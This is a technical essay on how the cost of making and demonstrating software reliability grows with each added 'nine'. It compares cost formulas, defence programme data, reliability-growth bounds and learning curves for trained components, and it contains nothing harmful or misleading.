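# How the cost of software assurance rises with required reliability, and what learned components change

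## Reliability, assurance and the two costs

Software reliability is the probability that a program will do what people need from it for a stated time and under stated conditions of use. Frequent failures are tolerable in many programs, but people who build software that steers aircraft or shuts down nuclear reactors must keep failures below a strict limit and convince someone else, usually a regulator, that they have done so. Both tasks cost more as the limit gets tighter, at a rate that depends on how engineers gain confidence in the program. They can find and repair faults, run statistical tests, follow the procedures in a standard, or prove mathematically that the program meets its specification. Many newer systems also contain components that engineers train on data instead of writing, and it is far from obvious that the same costs apply to them.

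### Failure rates and nines

Software fails when it does not do its job, either by doing nothing or by doing the wrong thing. The failure rate is how often this happens, and the sensible unit depends on the job. A flight controller runs continuously, so engineers count its failures per hour. A reactor's emergency shut-down system sits idle until something else goes wrong, so they count its failures per demand. For a driverless car, the natural unit is failures per mile. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that choosing the unit takes judgement. Flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more informative than a rate per hour.

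How often a device may fail, such as the controller that moves an airliner's control surfaces, depends on the harm the failure would cause. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, allows a "major" failure condition (a significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries) about once in 10⁵ flight hours, or about 11 years of non-stop running. It allows a "hazardous" one, where the crew may no longer be able to do their work properly or a few people may die, about once in 10⁷ hours, or 1,100 years. It allows a "catastrophic" one, which usually means losing the aircraft, about once in 10⁹ hours, or 114,000 years.

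A failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour matters because airlines fly many aircraft, though it looks excessive for a single aircraft that will be scrapped in thirty years. Littlewood and Strigini quote a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many systems of this kind.

These targets apply to the whole failure condition, whatever causes it. For software in a complex system, the FAA accepts "development assurance", which means planned work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where the harm would be worse. Standards define grades of this rigour, called assurance levels.

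Engineers call each tenfold cut in the failure rate a "nine", because going from 99% to 99.9% success adds a nine to the figure. Going from one failure in 10⁵ hours to one in 10⁷ takes two nines, and going from one in 10⁵ to one in 10⁹ takes four. F is the software's actual failure rate, and p is the rate that somebody must show it does not exceed.

### Why software fails at random

Software does not wear out. A fault, meaning a mistake in a program's design or code, is there from the first day and stays until someone removes it. An input that triggers the fault will make the program fail, in principle the same way every time. It may therefore seem odd to talk about probabilities, and Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, grant that in one sense software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification.

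The randomness in software failures comes from the conditions the software encounters. Suppose the controller mishandles one combination of a steep bank, a particular flap setting and a dead airspeed sensor. Nobody can say on which flight those three will next coincide. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that design faults therefore need the same probabilistic measures as hardware breakdowns, even though the mechanism is quite different. In practice, software isn't fully deterministic either, since some failures depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing.

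Butler and Finelli model software failure using q, the chance that any one input triggers a fault. Over n inputs, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is very close to 1 − exp(−qn) when q is small. A controller that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 36,000 inputs an hour, so its hourly failure rate F is about 36,000 × q. To keep F below 10⁻⁹ per hour, q must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, or fewer than three bad inputs in a hundred trillion. The model assumes that q is constant and that inputs are independent. Independence is a simplification, because real sensor readings a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. Butler and Finelli note that measurement would be even harder if q varied over time.

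If inputs trigger a program's failures, then its failure rate depends on how it is used. A system's operational profile is the distribution of inputs and conditions it meets in service, and a change in that profile can make a dependable program unreliable even when the code stays the same. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which was dependable on that rocket. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the rocket was lost.

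### Verification, assurance and certification

Verification is checking that software meets its stated requirements, whether by review, test, analysis or proof, so it depends on how those requirements are worded and understood. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells a forty-year-old case from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor and was required to leave all controlled variables as they were after any fault. The system engineers took "controlled variables" to include temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the words to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the valve that admits the catalyst. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. The program met the requirement as its programmers understood it, and would have passed a check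 against that reading.

Testing also requires a person or mechanism, called the test oracle, to decide whether each output was right. For the controller, this might be a second, slower model of the aircraft or an engineer looking at a plot. Butler and Finelli observe that judging the outputs can make a test take much longer than the real operation would. Computers have since become so cheap that engineers can simulate enormous amounts of running time, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, say that doubt then shifts to whether the oracle and the test equipment can be trusted.

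Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a claim about a system. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) instead defines it as the justified confidence itself, while *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines it as the grounds for sufficient confidence and limits it to the system's defined scope. The second definition is more useful here because people can estimate the cost of producing those grounds. They often present the grounds in an assurance case, which *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes as a set of claims justified by an argument based on evidence.

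Certification comes last and is an authority's formal decision that the assurance is sufficient. The authority mostly reviews evidence that the developer has paid for. The National Research Council suggests a rule of thumb that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to construct.

### Making it reliable and showing that it is

Making the software reliable, which means reducing F, is one cost, and showing that F is below p is another. People often confuse the two, and "the cost of reliability" could refer to either.

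Suppose a very good team finishes the controller and its true failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is low enough for the most safety-critical job on the aircraft. Nobody knows the true rate, so the team runs the controller on a test rig with realistic inputs for 46,000 hours, a little over five years, and it never fails. By Littlewood's figures, that record supports 99% confidence in a mean time to failure of about 10⁴ hours, which is 100,000 times shorter than the true value.

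A second controller on the same rig with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times worse, would still have about a 95% chance of running for 46,000 hours without a failure. Five years of failure-free testing can therefore hardly distinguish the two. Reliability is called ultra-high when the failure rate is too low for any practicable amount of testing to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli set the threshold at 10⁻⁷ per hour.

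Software is hard to assure partly because it lacks the continuity of physical things. A beam that holds forty tonnes will also hold thirty-nine, but a program that works at 9,999 metres may fail at 10,000 because a counter needs a fifth digit. So, as the National Research Council says, we can infer far less from a few test points for a program than for a beam.

Something similar happened at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system ran on about 100,000 lines of code, and the original requirement was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that the experts agreed their combined evidence from the development process, extensive testing and automated code analysis supported only one in 1,000. A re-examination of the wider plant's safety case found that one in 1,000 was enough. This decision did not change the software's reliability, which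 may well have met the original target all along.

Very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers could know this because many switches had been running for a long time. Such evidence comes after deployment, too late to inform the decision to deploy. Littlewood and Strigini write that even if good practice did achieve an ultra-high reliability target, "we would not know of our achievement" until after a very great deal of use.

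A developer can also pay the full cost of assurance and still have an unreliable system. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) starts from the observation that expensive analyses supporting tiny accident probabilities are often wrong.

The two costs overlap in a project's accounts. Testing lowers F when it finds a fault that someone then repairs properly, but when it finds nothing, it only adds to the evidence. The need for evidence also affects the design. The National Research Council thinks it is usually infeasible to build an assurance case once the software is finished, so developers who want one have to choose features, architecture and even programming language with the case in mind.

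### The cost exponent

The cost exponent, a, measures how fast these costs grow. Suppose that cost is proportional to (1/F)ᵃ, or to (1/p)ᵃ for the cost of showing reliability. Each further nine then multiplies the cost by 10ᵃ, so small differences in a become very large differences in cost over many nines, as the multipliers for the controller illustrate.

| Cost exponent | One nine | Two nines (10⁵ to 10⁷ hours) | Four nines (10⁵ to 10⁹ hours) |
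|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 million |

If the version reliable for 10⁵ hours cost $1 million, the version reliable for 10⁹ hours would cost about $4 million in the first row, which is feasible, but $10 billion in the second and $100 trillion in the third, which are not.

The exponent a is the base-10 logarithm of the cost ratio divided by the number of nines added. In Littlewood's test durations, raising the claim from 10⁴ to 10⁵ hours at 99% confidence raises the failure-free test time from 46,000 to 460,000 hours. If each test hour costs the same, one more nine multiplies the cost by ten, so a is 1.

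Making and showing can have different exponents, and then the larger one wins in the end. Imagine that at 10⁵ hours the controller costs $900,000 to make, with an exponent of 0.15, and $100,000 to show by testing, with an exponent of 1. Four nines later the making costs about $3.6 million and the showing $1 billion. (The prices are invented, but the shape doesn't depend on them much.)

A higher exponent is also different from a surcharge. If a new technology made every check five times more expensive at every level of reliability, the exponent a would stay the same. If it instead raised a from 1 to 1.2, the extra cost would be a factor of about 6 over four nines, close to the surcharge, but about 40 over eight nines. Finding out whether trained components bring a surcharge, a higher exponent or perhaps even a saving therefore requires prices at two or more levels of reliability.

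### Learned components, and code that an AI has written

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, whereas an ordinary component follows instructions that people wrote. For example, if the controller has to locate the runway, one team might write the geometric calculations that find it from radio signals. Another might collect a large set of labelled photographs and use a training procedure to adjust a neural network's millions of parameters until its answers match the labels.

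In the first version, a reviewer can find the line that corrects for the aircraft's height and name the requirement it serves. If a line has no requirement, or a requirement has no line, the reviewer can raise it with the programmers. In the second version, anyone with the file can print every parameter, but a parameter with the value 0.0371 does not correspond to any requirement, and changing it would slightly change the output for many photographs at once. This is why a learned component is hard to review line by line. The code that does the network's arithmetic is short and easy to review, but it reveals little about what this network does, because much the same code would serve for a network that recognises cats.

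Losing those links matters to safety engineers because their usual procedure, the V-model, depends on them. They break system requirements down into more and more specific ones, checking each step, and then verify and integrate the pieces, working back up to the full system. Shaw cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic and the V-model needs rigour. The word "probabilistic" needs qualifying, because a network with fixed parameters will normally give the same answer to the same picture, just as written code would. Its failures in service look random because the pictures arrive at random, and the same is true of written code. The network differs from written code in having no chain that links each requirement to particular lines.

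Code written by an AI system differs from a learned component because it is ordinary program text. A reviewer can read it, trace its lines to requirements, test it and in some cases prove things about it. Shaw holds that because generative AI is statistical, any assurance about its results can only be probabilistic. That is a serious worry for a network working inside the controller, but the claim seems too strong for source code, since a sound proof about a program does not depend on who or what wrote it.

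Shaw's other objection applies more strongly to AI-written code. Going straight from a plain-English prompt to a running program skips the step of showing that the specification matches the requirement, which is where the chemical reactor went wrong. The reasons behind design decisions may also be missing, because much of that knowledge was never in any text the AI could have learned from. A reviewer may then have to work out what the code was meant to do, which takes time even when the code is right.

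## Formulas that relate cost to failure rate

Using a single cost exponent assumes that each added nine of reliability multiplies the cost by the same factor, but engineers have also proposed formulas in which that factor shrinks or grows from one nine to the next. *High Reliability at Minimum Cost*, by Jones, a NASA engineer who works on life support, compares several of them. Jones expects any such formula to meet three conditions, which many different formulas can satisfy: every gain in reliability costs something, the cost rises as reliability rises, and perfect reliability costs an infinite amount.

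For example, suppose an emergency shut-down system fails on one demand in 100, and its owner wants it to fail on only one in 100,000. The failure rate must fall a thousandfold, from F₀ = 10⁻² to F = 10⁻⁵, which adds three nines of reliability. The original version cost C₀.

### Logarithmic, power-law and exponential costs

The engineer Eberhardt Rechtin proposed a rule of thumb in 1991 that each halving of the failure rate takes as much effort as the original development. Jones writes it as C = C₀[1 + log₂(F₀/F)]. One halving brings the total to 2C₀, and a second to 3C₀. A thousandfold cut is about ten halvings, so the better shut-down system costs about 11C₀. Each nine adds the same 3.3C₀ to a growing total, so the cost exponent a falls from 0.64 over the first nine to 0.16 over the third.

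Redundancy shows how costs could behave this way. If every copy of a unit failed on one demand in ten, and the copies failed independently, each extra copy would add a nine to the reliability at the same price. Jones uses this relationship to work out the cheapest number of copies. However, identical copies of a program share the same faults and tend to fail on the same input.

The power law is C = C₀(F₀/F)ᵃ, where a is constant. The three nines cost 5.6C₀ if a is 0.25 and 1,000C₀ if a is 1. With a at 0.25, the power law gives a lower cost than Rechtin's rule here, but a higher one after about five nines. A power law with any positive exponent eventually gives a higher cost than any logarithmic rule.

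Exponential formulas grow much faster. In one that Jones attributes to Misra and colleagues, cost is proportional to exp(b/F), where b is a constant. If the original shut-down system cost twice as much as one that almost never worked, the improved version would cost about 10³⁰¹ times as much as the useless one. Another, from Mettas, has two extra settings:

C = C₀ exp[(1 − f)(F₀ − F)/(F − F_min)]

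The parameter f, between 0 and 1, measures how feasible improvement is, and F_min is the lowest achievable failure rate. With both at zero, the three nines cost about 10⁴³⁴ times C₀. Raising f to 0.99 makes the early nines very cheap, but the fourth nine would still bring the total to about 10⁴³ times C₀. The table gives the total cost as a multiple of C₀.

| Formula | F = 10⁻³ | F = 10⁻⁴ | F = 10⁻⁵ |
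|---|---|---|---|
| Rechtin | 4.3 | 7.6 | 11 |
| Power law, a = 0.25 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Power law, a = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Mettas, f = 0.99, F_min = 0 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| Mettas, f = 0, F_min = 0 | 8,100 | 10⁴³ | 10⁴³⁴ |

Jones argues that a power law can approximate all these formulas if a may range from 0.25 to about 2.5, but this holds only for small improvements. He fitted the approximations on a graph whose cost axis stops at 10, and the simplest exponential curve passes 10 once the failure rate has fallen by a factor of 3.3, about half a nine. His power-law approximation to that curve has an exponent of 2.35. Over three nines, the approximation gives a cost of about 8 million times C₀, while the exponential formula gives 10⁴³⁴ times C₀.

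### What defence programmes paid

Data on actual costs are scarce. In *The Cost and Benefits of Reliability in Military Equipment*, a study for the US research institute RAND Corporation, Alexander (1988) found no existing data that dealt explicitly with the cost of reliability. He assembled nine cases from military programmes, including a helicopter, a jet engine and a ship's gun, and compared the percentage gain in reliability (mostly the mean time between failures) with the percentage increase in development spending. He estimated that a 10% gain in reliability raises development spending by 5%, a doubling raises it by 20%, and a fivefold gain raises it by at least 50%.

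Jones's exponent of 0.25 comes from a curve through those estimates. The curve has an R² (the share of the variation that it accounts for) of 0.99, but this mostly shows that one smooth curve can follow another, because the estimates are rounded values from a line that Alexander had already fitted. In the nine cases themselves, the correlation was 0.64, or an R² of only about 0.4. For example, the Phalanx gun's reliability nearly tripled for 5.4% more development money, whereas the F100 jet engine's rose only 74% for 40% more.

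Alexander also warns that his figures are too optimistic for a typical programme. Seven of the nine programmes aimed to improve existing equipment, and managers tend to approve such programmes when they expect low costs or high returns.

Alexander doubted that one exponent would hold along the whole curve. Tyre makers told him that a 40,000-mile tyre costs only 15% more to produce than a 20,000-mile one. A 75,000-mile tyre would cost several times as much as the 40,000-mile one, and they weren't sure they could make a 100,000-mile tyre. The cost exponent a is therefore about 0.2 for the first step and, if "several" means three, about 1.7 for the next. Alexander suspected that military equipment follows a similar curve, flat and then steep. Of the formulas in the table, only Mettas's with a high f has this shape.

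Two other sets of defence data point to much higher exponents. The larger comes from Forbes, Long and colleagues (2008), in *Developing a Reliability Investment Model*, a study for the US Defense Department. They collected 17 programmes, mostly in aviation, and fitted this relationship with an R² of 0.81:

investment = unit price × [(F₀/F − 1)/0.3659]^2.119

The term F₀/F − 1 is the proportional gain in the time between failures, so it equals 1 when that time doubles. Jones took the formula from *Using System Dynamics to Estimate Reductions in Life-Cycle Costs* by Killingsworth, Speciale and Martin, who had taken the chart from a talk by Charles McQueary, then the Pentagon's head of operational testing. Jones also reports a study by Lubas of five defence systems, which leads to C/C₀ = 10.6(F₀/F − 1)^2.92.

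Jones approximates these two relationships by power laws with exponents of 3.5 and 4.2. Those exponents are too high for large improvements, because subtracting 1 from F₀/F hardly matters once the ratio is large, and the formulas are then close to power laws with exponents of about 2.1 and 2.9. For the thousandfold cut, the formula from Forbes and colleagues gives a multiple of about 19 million, while an exponent of 3.5 would give 32 billion. Neither number is a forecast, because the largest improvement among the 17 programmes was about twentyfold.

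The lower exponents are also doubtful. Jones treats the price in the formula as the system's original cost, but it is the average price of one production unit. The Predator drone programme, for instance, spent $39.1 million on reliability, 9.3 times the $4.2 million price of one drone. Alexander would have compared that spending with the cost of developing the drone, which would probably give a far smaller ratio.

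Dividing investment by unit price also affects the slope, because the ratio can be enormous for cheap parts. One programme spent $0.7 million on seals for a jet engine's nozzle, about 700 times the price of a unit, and made them last more than nine times as long between failures. The F-22 fighter programme spent $275 million, only 1.5 times the price of an aircraft, and gained 11%. The comparison shows that seals are easier to improve than fighters, but it is little help in estimating what another nine of reliability would cost for either. Forbes and colleagues got their exponent of 2.1 by predicting improvement from investment and then inverting the result. Predicting investment from improvement with the same data would lower the exponent to about 1.7.

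Lubas's result may not be independent evidence either. Five of the 17 programmes had already appeared in a 2007 study by the same research group. A line through those five alone has a slope of 0.343, the same as Lubas's, and the largest proportional gains in the two sets are 6.74 and 6.75, so both results probably come from much the same five systems.

A series of costs for one system as it improves would settle the matter. Jones writes that such data seem to be unavailable, but Alexander's cases include a short series for Carousel, an aircraft navigation system. Its makers spent $78 million to raise the mean time between failures from 100 hours to between 500 and 600, and then $38 million to reach 1,000. That works out to $30–34 million per halving of the failure rate in the first round and $38–52 million in the second. Alexander's percentages imply that the original development cost about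 $45 million, so Rechtin's rule fits fairly well here, though this is only two rounds of improvement on one piece of hardware.

All these data come from systems far less reliable than safety-critical software needs to be. The best of the 17 systems failed about once in 6,600 hours, which is more than 100,000 times the rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour that aviation regulators ask for in the worst cases. Most of the systems were hardware, which engineers can often improve by running it cooler or fitting thicker fasteners, and these methods don't apply to software. The investments also covered only the cost of making systems reliable, and Forbes and colleagues left the cost of demonstrating that reliability to later work. Some cost models are specific to software. *A Trade-off Model Between Cost and Reliability* (Burnett, 1995) proposes one that estimates development cost from a reliability target for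 each module, and the widely used COCOMO II adjusts its estimate according to the reliability required.

### Ten times the cost, or the same work again

Site reliability engineers, who keep internet services running, commonly estimate that each additional nine of reliability costs ten times as much. Jones takes this rule from a 2020 post by Jack Shirazi on Expedia's technology blog. Each nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten, so the rule is a power law with an exponent of 1.

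Andrej Karpathy, who led work on self-driving at Tesla for five years, gave a very different rule in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel: "Every single nine is the same amount of work." He counted a demonstration that works 90% of the time as the first nine. His rule is logarithmic, like Rechtin's, but under Rechtin's each nine costs more, at 3.3 times the original development.

If the first nine costs $1 million, five nines cost $5 million in total under Karpathy's rule. If each nine instead costs ten times the one before, the total is about $11.1 billion, more than 2,000 times as much.

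Neither rule has much evidence behind it. Shirazi presents the tenfold figure as a rule of thumb, and Jones adds no data to it. The figure also usually refers to availability, the share of the time that a service works, which a company can improve by repairing failures faster without making them rarer. Karpathy was relying on memory, and he wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three in his five years there. He didn't say how much Tesla spent on each nine, so the cost might have risen even if each took the same time. The Technium's *The March of Nines*, a blog essay, attributes the rule of equal work to "workplace folklore" and the tenfold increase to "some technologists".

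Improving technology could also make one rule look like the other. Alexander points out that new technology and accumulated experience lower the whole cost curve over time. If each nine took ten times the work with fixed tools, but the tools became ten times more productive between one nine and the next, every nine would take the team the same amount of work.

The two rules could also describe different parts of one bill. Forbes and colleagues built a second model, of engineers who test a system, wait for failures and fix the causes. If every fix works completely and the engineers leave no known fault alone, the model reduces to:

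cost = k₁(F₀/F − 1) + k₂ ln(F₀/F)

The k₁ term is the cost of running the tests. It grows about tenfold with each nine, because the remaining faults cause failures less and less often. The k₂ term is the cost of the fixes, and it rises by a fixed amount with each nine. If k₁ is $1,000 and k₂ is $100,000, the first nine costs $239,000 and the second $320,000, which a team might well call roughly the same work. The third costs about $1.1 million and the fourth $9.2 million, and by then the tenfold rule is close to right.

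This model has had little testing against real programmes. Forbes and colleagues calibrated the test-and-fix version on 26 cases, using expert estimates of cost rather than spending records. Fixes to military hardware typically remove only about 70% of a fault's failure rate. At that figure, no amount of testing and fixing could cut the overall rate by more than a factor of about 3.3, so a tenfold cut (one additional nine of reliability) would require changing the design.

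## Removing faults: debugging and retraining

Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the faults that remain after each repair cause failures less often and take longer to find. Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, use records from a command-and-control program in which testing removed 136 faults in 21 weeks. After three and a half years the total had reached only 188, so the later faults were found about 20 times more slowly, although people may also have been testing less by then.

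### How rare the remaining faults are

The best-known data come from Edward Adams of IBM, who in 1984 published an analysis of faults that customers had reported in the company's software between 1975 and 1980. He estimated how often each fault would cause a failure. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) reports that about 2% of the faults caused most of the failures, while a third effectively never caused one. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) describes that third as faults that would each cause less than one failure in 60,000 months, or 5,000 years, of operation. IBM could see such faults only because many customers were running the same software.

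A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years has a failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is harmless in most programs. A thousand such faults together would cause a failure every five years. Ladkin treats the third of faults that are this rare as a third of customers' reports, and infers that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. This doesn't follow, because faults that hardly ever cause a failure can't account for a third of the failures. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance comes from a few high-rate faults found early. He thought that once code has had some hundreds of months of use, a typical user does better to wait for a failure than to install most of the fixes.

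The structure of programs may explain why fault rates vary so much. A faulty line inside many nested conditions runs only when every one of them has the required result, so the chance of reaching it is the product of many separate probabilities. Such products tend towards a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, found roughly this pattern in a 10,000-line program written for the European Space Agency. They also quote fits to five of the IBM products, in which a fault one standard deviation above the median on that scale causes failures 13 to 33 times as often as the median fault.

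### Waiting for the 23rd bug

Engineers use reliability growth models to predict a program's future failure rate from its record of failures and repairs. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from Nagel and Skrivan, who had tested six programs and estimated the failure rate after each repair. For program A1, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair, 0.11 after the second, 0.0026 after the third and 0.00077 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures, which assumes that each repair divides the failure rate by the same factor. For A1, that factor was about 4.1.

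The target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, that is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted line, program A1 reaches the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would cause a failure on only about one input in 10¹⁴ and would take 340,000 years on average to appear. On their fitted lines, the other five programs need 9 to 58 repairs, and the average wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

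Six points are a weak basis for predicting the next 17 repairs. A1's last three recorded repairs divided the failure rate by only about 1.5 each, and at that pace the program would need about 65 more. The wait for the last bug would be even longer, roughly a million years, because smaller steps put the last bug's failure rate closer to the target. So the conclusion depends much more on the target than on the fitted line.

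Each bug takes 4.1 times as long to find as the one before, and removing it divides the failure rate by 4.1. Test time is therefore inversely proportional to the failure rate, and if every hour of testing costs the same, the cost exponent a is 1. The last bug alone accounts for about three-quarters of the total test time.

Faster testing reduces the time each nine takes without changing the exponent. Butler and Finelli also consider a slow system that takes one input a minute, must fail less than once in 10⁹ hours, and can be tested 1,000 times faster than real time. A1 would then need 17 repairs, and the last bug would take 42 years to find. A thousand computers could find it in about 15 days, but each further nine would still need ten times as much computing.

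### A bound that needs only the number of faults

Butler and Finelli had to assume that the failure rate falls along a straight line. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derive a similar law without that assumption. Take one fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per hour. Its chance of surviving t hours of testing is e^(−λt), so on average it adds λe^(−λt) to the failure rate afterwards. If λ is high, testers have almost certainly found the fault, and if λ is low, the fault hardly matters. The worst value is λ = 1/t, which adds 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. If a program starts with N faults, its expected failure rate after t hours therefore satisfies:

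F ≤ N/(et)

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours of testing, the program should average no more than one failure in 272 hours. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take about four million years of testing. Even with a single fault, it would take 42,000 years.

Careful programming reduces N. Ladkin puts good practice at less than one fault per 1,000 delivered lines, and the best project he cites achieved 0.04. Cutting the fault density from one to 0.04 divides the bound by 25 after any given amount of testing, but each additional nine of reliability still takes ten times as long as the one before.

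Bishop and Bloomfield assume that the operational profile is stable, that removing one fault doesn't change the failure rates of the others, and that engineers correct every fault the first time it causes a failure. They argue that violating these assumptions usually has a limited effect in the long run. If engineers need d failures to diagnose each fault, the bound is d times higher. A bad correction adds a new fault whose test time starts at the correction, which matters less as testing continues. A new way of using the software is more serious because it exposes untested inputs, and the failure rate can jump until those inputs have been tested too.

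The bound held up fairly well against failure records from several systems, including telephone switches whose time between failures was sometimes more than ten times better than the bound. But these were not true predictions, because a forecaster would have to estimate N before testing began. For the switches, Bishop and Bloomfield took N to be one and a half times the number of faults already known, and in one experiment they used the exact number found.

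The bound also allows an exponent below 1. If a program's faults are all similar in frequency, testing barely lowers the failure rate until it has run for about as long as a typical fault takes to cause a failure, and then the rate drops quickly. For one such distribution the rate eventually falls as 1/t², so a = 0.5. When fault rates are spread over many orders of magnitude, as in Adams's data, some fault is always close to the worst case and the failure rate keeps falling as roughly 1/t.

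Brady, Anderson and Ball derive the same law using methods borrowed from thermodynamics in their 1999 technical report, *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*. Their main argument is that if engineers fix every bug that causes a failure, bugs disappear at the rate at which tests fail. That rate only goes down, so after t tests engineers must have removed at least t × F bugs, where F is the failure rate at the end. They can't have removed more than the N bugs present at the start, so F can't exceed N/t.

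Brady and colleagues also argue that large systems stay close to this limit, with F ≈ k/t for some constant k, once testers have run many more tests than there were bugs but far fewer than there are possible inputs. This claim is less certain than the limit itself. It depends on the system being large enough for statistical arguments, and its main support is that the spread of fault rates in Adams's data is about right.

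If F is k/t, each tenfold increase in testing removes about the same number of bugs, 2.3 × k. This agrees with the test-and-fix model of Forbes and colleagues, in which each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of repair work.

Brady and colleagues also explain why a new tester often finds important bugs in software that has just passed a long series of tests. The first tester's low failure rate applies only to the kinds of input that tester tends to choose. Brady and colleagues suggest that testers work in parallel, since each will then find bugs more often.

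### When to stop

Developers of most software don't aim for the lowest possible failure rate. Optimal-release-time models, which Huang and Lyu trace to Okumoto and Goel, add up the cost of testing, the cost of fixing faults during testing and the cost of fixing the rest after release. Fixing a fault after release usually costs about ten times as much as fixing it during testing. The cheapest time to release is when another hour of testing costs as much as it is expected to save.

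Suppose an hour of testing costs $10, a fix costs $1,000 before release and $10,000 after, and each failure reveals one fault. Testing should stop when the software fails about once in 900 hours. If a fault found in service destroyed an aircraft and cost $1 billion, testing should continue until the failure rate was about 10⁻⁸ per hour. An owner can use these models to choose a target failure rate F, but the work needed to reach it still grows as 1/F.

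### Learning curves as cost curves

Suppose the runway-finding network keeps failing in fog at dusk. Engineers have no faulty line of code to repair, so they usually add photographs of runways in those conditions to the training data and retrain the network.

A learning curve shows how a network's error falls as the amount of training data, D, grows. Over a wide range, error is often roughly proportional to D^(−β), so the data needed to reach a given error are roughly proportional to (1/error)^(1/β). If each example costs the same and the failure rate equals the error, the cost exponent a is 1/β.

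| β | Cost exponent a | Data for one nine | Data for two nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2,200 times | 4.6 million times |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 billion times | 10²⁰ times |

Measured values of β tend to be low. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, found values between about 0.07 and 0.35 across translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found about 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computing power. On these figures, adding a nine by retraining costs far more than adding one by debugging. Data is also only part of the cost, because training on more examples takes more computing, and a larger data set usually requires a larger network.

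One explanation for the difference is that a program has a limited number of faults, while the world contains an almost unlimited number of kinds of case. If a network learned each kind of case perfectly after one example, a kind that makes up a share λ of the data would be absent from n examples with probability close to e^(−λn), so the error would follow the same formula as in Bishop and Bloomfield's derivation. With N kinds of case, the bound would again be about N/(en), and β would be close to 1. Needing 50 examples of each kind instead of one would raise the cost by a large factor but leave β much the same.

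If there is no limit to the number of kinds, the bound no longer applies. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses a model in which the kinds become steadily rarer without ever running out, and shows that β can take any value between 0 and 1. A lower β means that more of the total error comes from very rare cases. The model is far simpler than a real network, which can often get a case right without having seen one like it. But it suggests that the exponent depends on how much variety the component has to handle. A network that reads one instrument in a fixed position may have a much better exponent than one that interprets the view from a window.

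### Where the comparison breaks down

Learning curves often show average loss, a penalty for being wrong or unsure, averaged over the test data. Loss can fall because the network has become more confident about answers it was already getting right, which doesn't reduce failures. The average can also hide serious failures, since one disastrous answer in ten million barely affects it.

There is evidence that lower loss improves behaviour. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo (2025) trained driving models on data from 500,000 hours of driving. Loss fell as a power of the compute used, and performance also improved in simulations where the model's own choices affected what happened next. These results are averages, and extrapolating from them to a rate of one failure in ten million hours would be risky.

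Learning curves also flatten. Some photographs are too blurred for anyone to judge, and some have the wrong label, so measured error eventually approaches a floor, much like F_min in Mettas's formula. Close to the floor, more data of the same kind barely reduce the error, and the cost exponent rises without limit. Part of this floor comes from errors in the test set rather than in the network. If 10 labels in a test set of 10,000 are wrong, a perfect network will appear to fail once in 1,000 cases. Better labels would remove these apparent failures, and a better camera might reduce the blur.

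Engineers can select training data instead of collecting it at random. *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) showed that error can fall faster than a power law as the training set grows if developers keep only the most informative examples. Choosing those examples well is difficult, and someone still has to collect the larger set to choose from.

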